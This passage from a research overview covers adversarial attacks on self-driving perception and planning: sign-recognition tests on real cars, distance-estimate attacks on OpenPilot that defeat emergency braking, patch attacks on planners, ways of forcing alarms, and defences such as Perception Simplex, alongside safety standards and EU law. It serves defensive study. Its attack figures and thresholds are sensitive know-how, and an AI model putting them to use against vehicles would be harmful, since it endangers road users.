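*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign recognition in four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They used three published attacks, each computed on two public detectors, on stop signs and 25 mph signs, and tried each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

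The attacks never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the attacks' inventors had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between networks.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is a major reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it, waited up to a minute and drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work whenever the car might detect the sign, while a false sign needs to be detected only once. Under a measure that accounts for this, the success rates of some attacks fell from between 50 and 90% to at most 6.6%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the network.

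However, the car with the vulnerable stop-sign function had this memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack, so differences between the networks may matter more. The cars were also moving at only 5 mph in bright sunlight, and the researchers checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign, not whether the car braked. The results show that published attacks transfer poorly to these cars, but not how well the cars would resist an attack designed for them.

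### Wrong distances and wrong paths

Remembering a detection helps less when an attack corrupts a measurement that the car needs continuously. In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that thousands of people use in their own cars. When the car ahead was within 20 metres, a strong gradient attack shifted the system's estimate of the distance to it by 34 metres on average, compared with 0.3 metres for random noise.

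Randomly resizing and padding the image reduced the 34-metre error to 5 metres. But it also made cars 60 to 80 metres away appear about 21 metres too close, which would cause unnecessary braking. It had much the same effect on images with only random noise added.

Automatic emergency braking can catch such an error if it measures the gap independently. *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system that divides the gap by the closing speed to get a time to collision. The system starts braking when this time falls below $v/3.8$ seconds and brakes fully when it falls below $v/9.8$ seconds, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second.

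If a car at 50 mph is 20 metres behind another at 30 mph, the time to collision is 2.2 seconds, just under the 2.3 seconds that trigger full braking. If an attack inflates the measured gap by 34 metres, the system calculates 6.0 seconds and does not brake, because braking starts only below 5.9. The researchers conclude that independent sensors for emergency braking are critical. Attacks on steering remained hard to counter in their simulations, though highly alert drivers prevented more of the accidents. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites an earlier demonstration in which a patch on the road made a car leave its lane before a driver could react.

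Some newer systems compute the car's path directly from sensor data, with no separate tracker to compensate for a bad frame. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on several such planners using recorded drives. One fixed patch raised the rate at which the DiffusionDrive planner came dangerously close to a collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. The collision rate was 13.6% with the patch, compared with 38.4% under an attack that could change the pixels of each frame separately.

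### Driving scores can mislead too

An open-loop test runs the planner on recorded data, so its decisions do not affect what happens next, whereas in a closed-loop test they move the simulated car and change the planner's later input. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) compared the two after training planners on dangerous scenes. Training on one set of scenes gave DiffusionDrive its best open-loop collision rate but a closed-loop rate of 38.8%, slightly worse than the 37.5% without the extra training. Training on scenes tailored to the planner's weaknesses lowered the closed-loop rate to 19.2%, although the open-loop rate was worse than with the first set.

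Even a closed-loop score can combine very different outcomes. *AD²* (2026) uses a common driving score that multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty factor for each violation, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 50, the same as one that stops safely halfway. Two defences can therefore have the same average score even if one allows more collisions and the other makes the car stop early, so a test needs to report collisions and route completion separately.

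### What to do when the alarm sounds

An alarm prevents an accident only if the vehicle can respond with a safer action. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety monitor as a component that checks whether the system is violating a safety property and triggers a corrective action. The survey finds that most research covers only how to detect unsafe predictions, while safety engineers also have to plan how the system reacts.

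The vehicle can ignore the suspect channel if it can identify which one is wrong and drive using the others. But if an alarm switches off the camera, an attacker can trigger the alarm deliberately and then need only fool the lidar.

Slowing down is a suitable response when the evidence of an attack is weak. Reducing speed from 50 to 30 km/h shortens the distance a car needs to brake gently to a stop from 28 metres to 10. Stopping gives more protection on a quiet street but could cause a crash on a motorway. A drone can't hover until someone investigates, because its battery will run out.

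Handing over to a driver takes time. Chen, Xiao and colleagues assume an average reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres in that time, which is more than its braking distance. A handover can help when a camera has become unreliable, but it is too slow when a pedestrian is 30 metres ahead. A car without a driver needs another response in either case.

Safety functions can also conflict with each other. OpenPilot's firmware blocks any command to brake harder than 3.5 m/s², which protects against a faulty command. From 50 mph, a car braking at that rate takes 71 metres to stop. At 9.8 m/s², the deceleration used to set the full-braking threshold, it would take about 25 metres. The researchers therefore gave emergency braking priority over the firmware check in their simulations.

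### Triggering alarms on purpose

An attacker who only wants to stop a vehicle has an easier task than one who wants to hide a pedestrian, because the altered image only has to make the perception channels disagree. It doesn't have to produce a believable scene or fool several channels in the same way. Even random noise set off Klingner and colleagues' edge detector.

An attacker can stop some vehicles without fooling a neural network. *Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) looks for flaws that make planning software so cautious that an attacker can halt the vehicle by changing its physical surroundings. The timing of an attack can also affect whether it succeeds. *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety* (2020) describes malware inside the vehicle that alters a few camera pixels at a well-chosen moment. The malware forced emergency braking in 640 of 851 simulated runs (75.2%), compared with 3 of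 131 (2.3%) for random attacks.

*Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) rates attacks that freeze a vehicle as low in severity and attacks that steer it off the road as high. The low rating is reasonable for one car on an empty street, but less so for a car that stops in a fast lane or for a printed pattern that stops every car of one model.

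One way to limit the damage from forced alarms is to match the response to the evidence. The vehicle could slow down if only the camera networks raised an alarm, and brake hard only if an obstacle appeared in the camera, lidar or radar data. Forced alarms would then delay the passengers, and the attacker would have to create a false obstacle to cause an emergency stop. However, the vehicle would respond less strongly to a real attack that had hidden the obstacle from every sensor.

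### What redundancy costs in computation

A robust student adds no computation in the vehicle. ICNet runs at 19 frames a second, or about 53 milliseconds per image, and a robust student of the same design would take the same time. Running three such networks one after another would take 158 milliseconds, and a vehicle at 50 km/h would travel 1.5 metres during the added delay. Running them in parallel would require about three times the hardware and power.

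Compressing a student to fit on a small device can make it less robust. Savva and colleagues note that adversarial training becomes much less effective when developers store a network's weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit numbers, a common way to save memory. Developers therefore need to measure robust accuracy on the compressed network that will run in the vehicle.

Distillation can also reduce the computation that another defence needs. Savva and colleagues clean images with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in many small steps. They combined distillation with a method that takes fewer, larger steps, which made the cleaning as much as 60 times faster and the model more than 85% smaller. Accuracy under a strong adaptive attack rose from 55.7% to 74.3%. That attack uses an approximate gradient through the cleaning steps, so an attack with a better approximation might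 lower the accuracy.

### A simple layer that limits a learned one

A second channel doesn't have to be another neural network. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) divide the vehicle's software into two layers in *Perception Simplex* and a related design, Synergistic Redundancy. The mission layer is a complete driving system, which was Apollo 5.0 in their tests. The safety layer uses only algorithms that engineers can analyse and verify, and it overrides the mission layer when that layer misses an obstacle in the car's path.

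The safety layer's task is deliberately small. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is in the way, but not whether it is a lorry or a pedestrian. In one of the fatal accidents that Bansal and colleagues review, a car's perception system kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and ended up ignoring the person. The safety layer instead groups lidar points by simple geometry. From the spacing of the laser beams, the researchers derive when it is certain to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$, both in metres:

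$$y \ge 0.037x - 0.034$$

The rear of a saloon car is about 0.75 metres high, so detection is guaranteed within 21.2 metres. Subtracting a safety margin of 0.1 metres leaves a stopping distance $D$ of 21.1 metres. If the car can brake at $a$ and its software takes $L$ seconds to react, the highest safe speed is

$$v_{\max} = -aL + \sqrt{(aL)^2 + 2aD}$$

With $a = 7.5$ m/s² and $L = 0.01$ seconds, this gives 17.7 m/s, or 64 km/h. The limit falls to 41 km/h for an object 0.3 metres high, and to 45 km/h for the saloon car on a wet road that halves the braking force. The safety layer's measured worst-case delay was 48 milliseconds, longer than the 0.01 seconds assumed here, but using that figure lowers the limit by only about 1 km/h.

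While the car drives, the safety layer compares its own obstacles with those of the mission layer and chooses among four responses:

- It limits the speed so that the guaranteed detection range covers the stopping distance. The safe speed falls to about a third in haze and a tenth in dense fog.
- It brakes hard if the mission layer has missed an obstacle that the car could hit before stopping.
- It only informs the mission layer if the missed obstacle poses no risk.
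- It tells the car to find a safe place to stop if the lidar data become too poor for the guarantee.

Bansal and colleagues simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle at speeds of 5 to 40 m/s from distances of 10 to 100 metres, running each version of the system 800 times. Below the speed limit, the version that missed obstacles did as well as one that braked as soon as the run began. Some starting positions still led to collisions because no car could have stopped in time.

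The check is also cheap. Detecting obstacles and handling faults took 8 milliseconds on average, compared with 70 for the mission layer's perception.

This design defends well against attacks that hide objects from learned networks. A patch in the camera image has no effect on the safety layer. Cao and colleagues' specially shaped cone probably wouldn't fool it either, because moving each surface point by up to 2 centimetres hardly changes the object's height or width. But Bansal and colleagues exclude deliberate interference with the lidar from their guarantee. An attacker who adds false points could make the car brake hard, and one who removes real points could hide an obstacle. The safety layer also doesn't intervene when the mission layer detects an obstacle and drives into it anyway, so it wouldn't stop an attack on planning.

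A simple layer also needs a requirement it can check directly. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a robot that must not hit anyone. A monitor can compare the robot's braking distance with the distance to the nearest object on a laser scanner. Obeying a stop sign has no such measurement, because a sign's meaning depends on more than its shape. Monitors for such tasks have to judge the learned network itself, and the survey warns that adversarial inputs are likely to fool general-purpose monitors. It recommends specific protection and gives defensive distillation as an example, although Carlini and Wagner had broken that defence in 2016.

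### What standards and law require

ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of electronics in road vehicles (second edition, 2018), treats failures as dependent when the probability that they occur together differs from the product of their separate probabilities. Dependent failures include common-mode failures and cases in which one failure leads to another. The standard lets a developer split a demanding safety requirement into less demanding requirements on two components, but only after an analysis shows that the components are sufficiently independent. Mobileye's multiplication of failure rates has to meet the same condition.

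The dependent failure analysis in ISO 26262 looks for anything that couples components, including shared inputs and identical parts. Networks that read the same camera image are coupled by that input. However, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity and ISO 21448 covers hazards from functions that work as designed but not well enough. An adversarial input involves all three subjects, so a safety team and a security team could each leave it to the other.

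ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends the safety standards to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, design, testing and monitoring in use, and calls for a reasoned argument from the developer, with evidence, that the AI component is safe enough. As a publicly available specification, it is a preliminary form of standard and is binding only if a contract or regulation makes it so.

Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, developers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The article also requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later operation. The student in the Braunschweig framework keeps changing, so it could have this problem if it learned from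 an attacked teacher.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The listed uses include safety components in road traffic management.

Neither date makes Article 15 directly binding on an ordinary car. Article 2(2) exempts products covered by certain older laws from most of the Act, and those laws include the EU's type-approval rules, under which an authority approves a vehicle model before sale. Under Articles 107 and 109, the European Commission must instead take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new technical rules for AI safety components in vehicles. Article 15 can therefore affect cars only through those rules.

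Type-approved cars already have to meet UN Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. It requires manufacturers to assess the risks of attack and manage them throughout a vehicle's life. Neither the regulation nor Article 15 sets a perturbation bound, standard attack or minimum robust accuracy, so a manufacturer has to justify its own choice of test to the approval authority.
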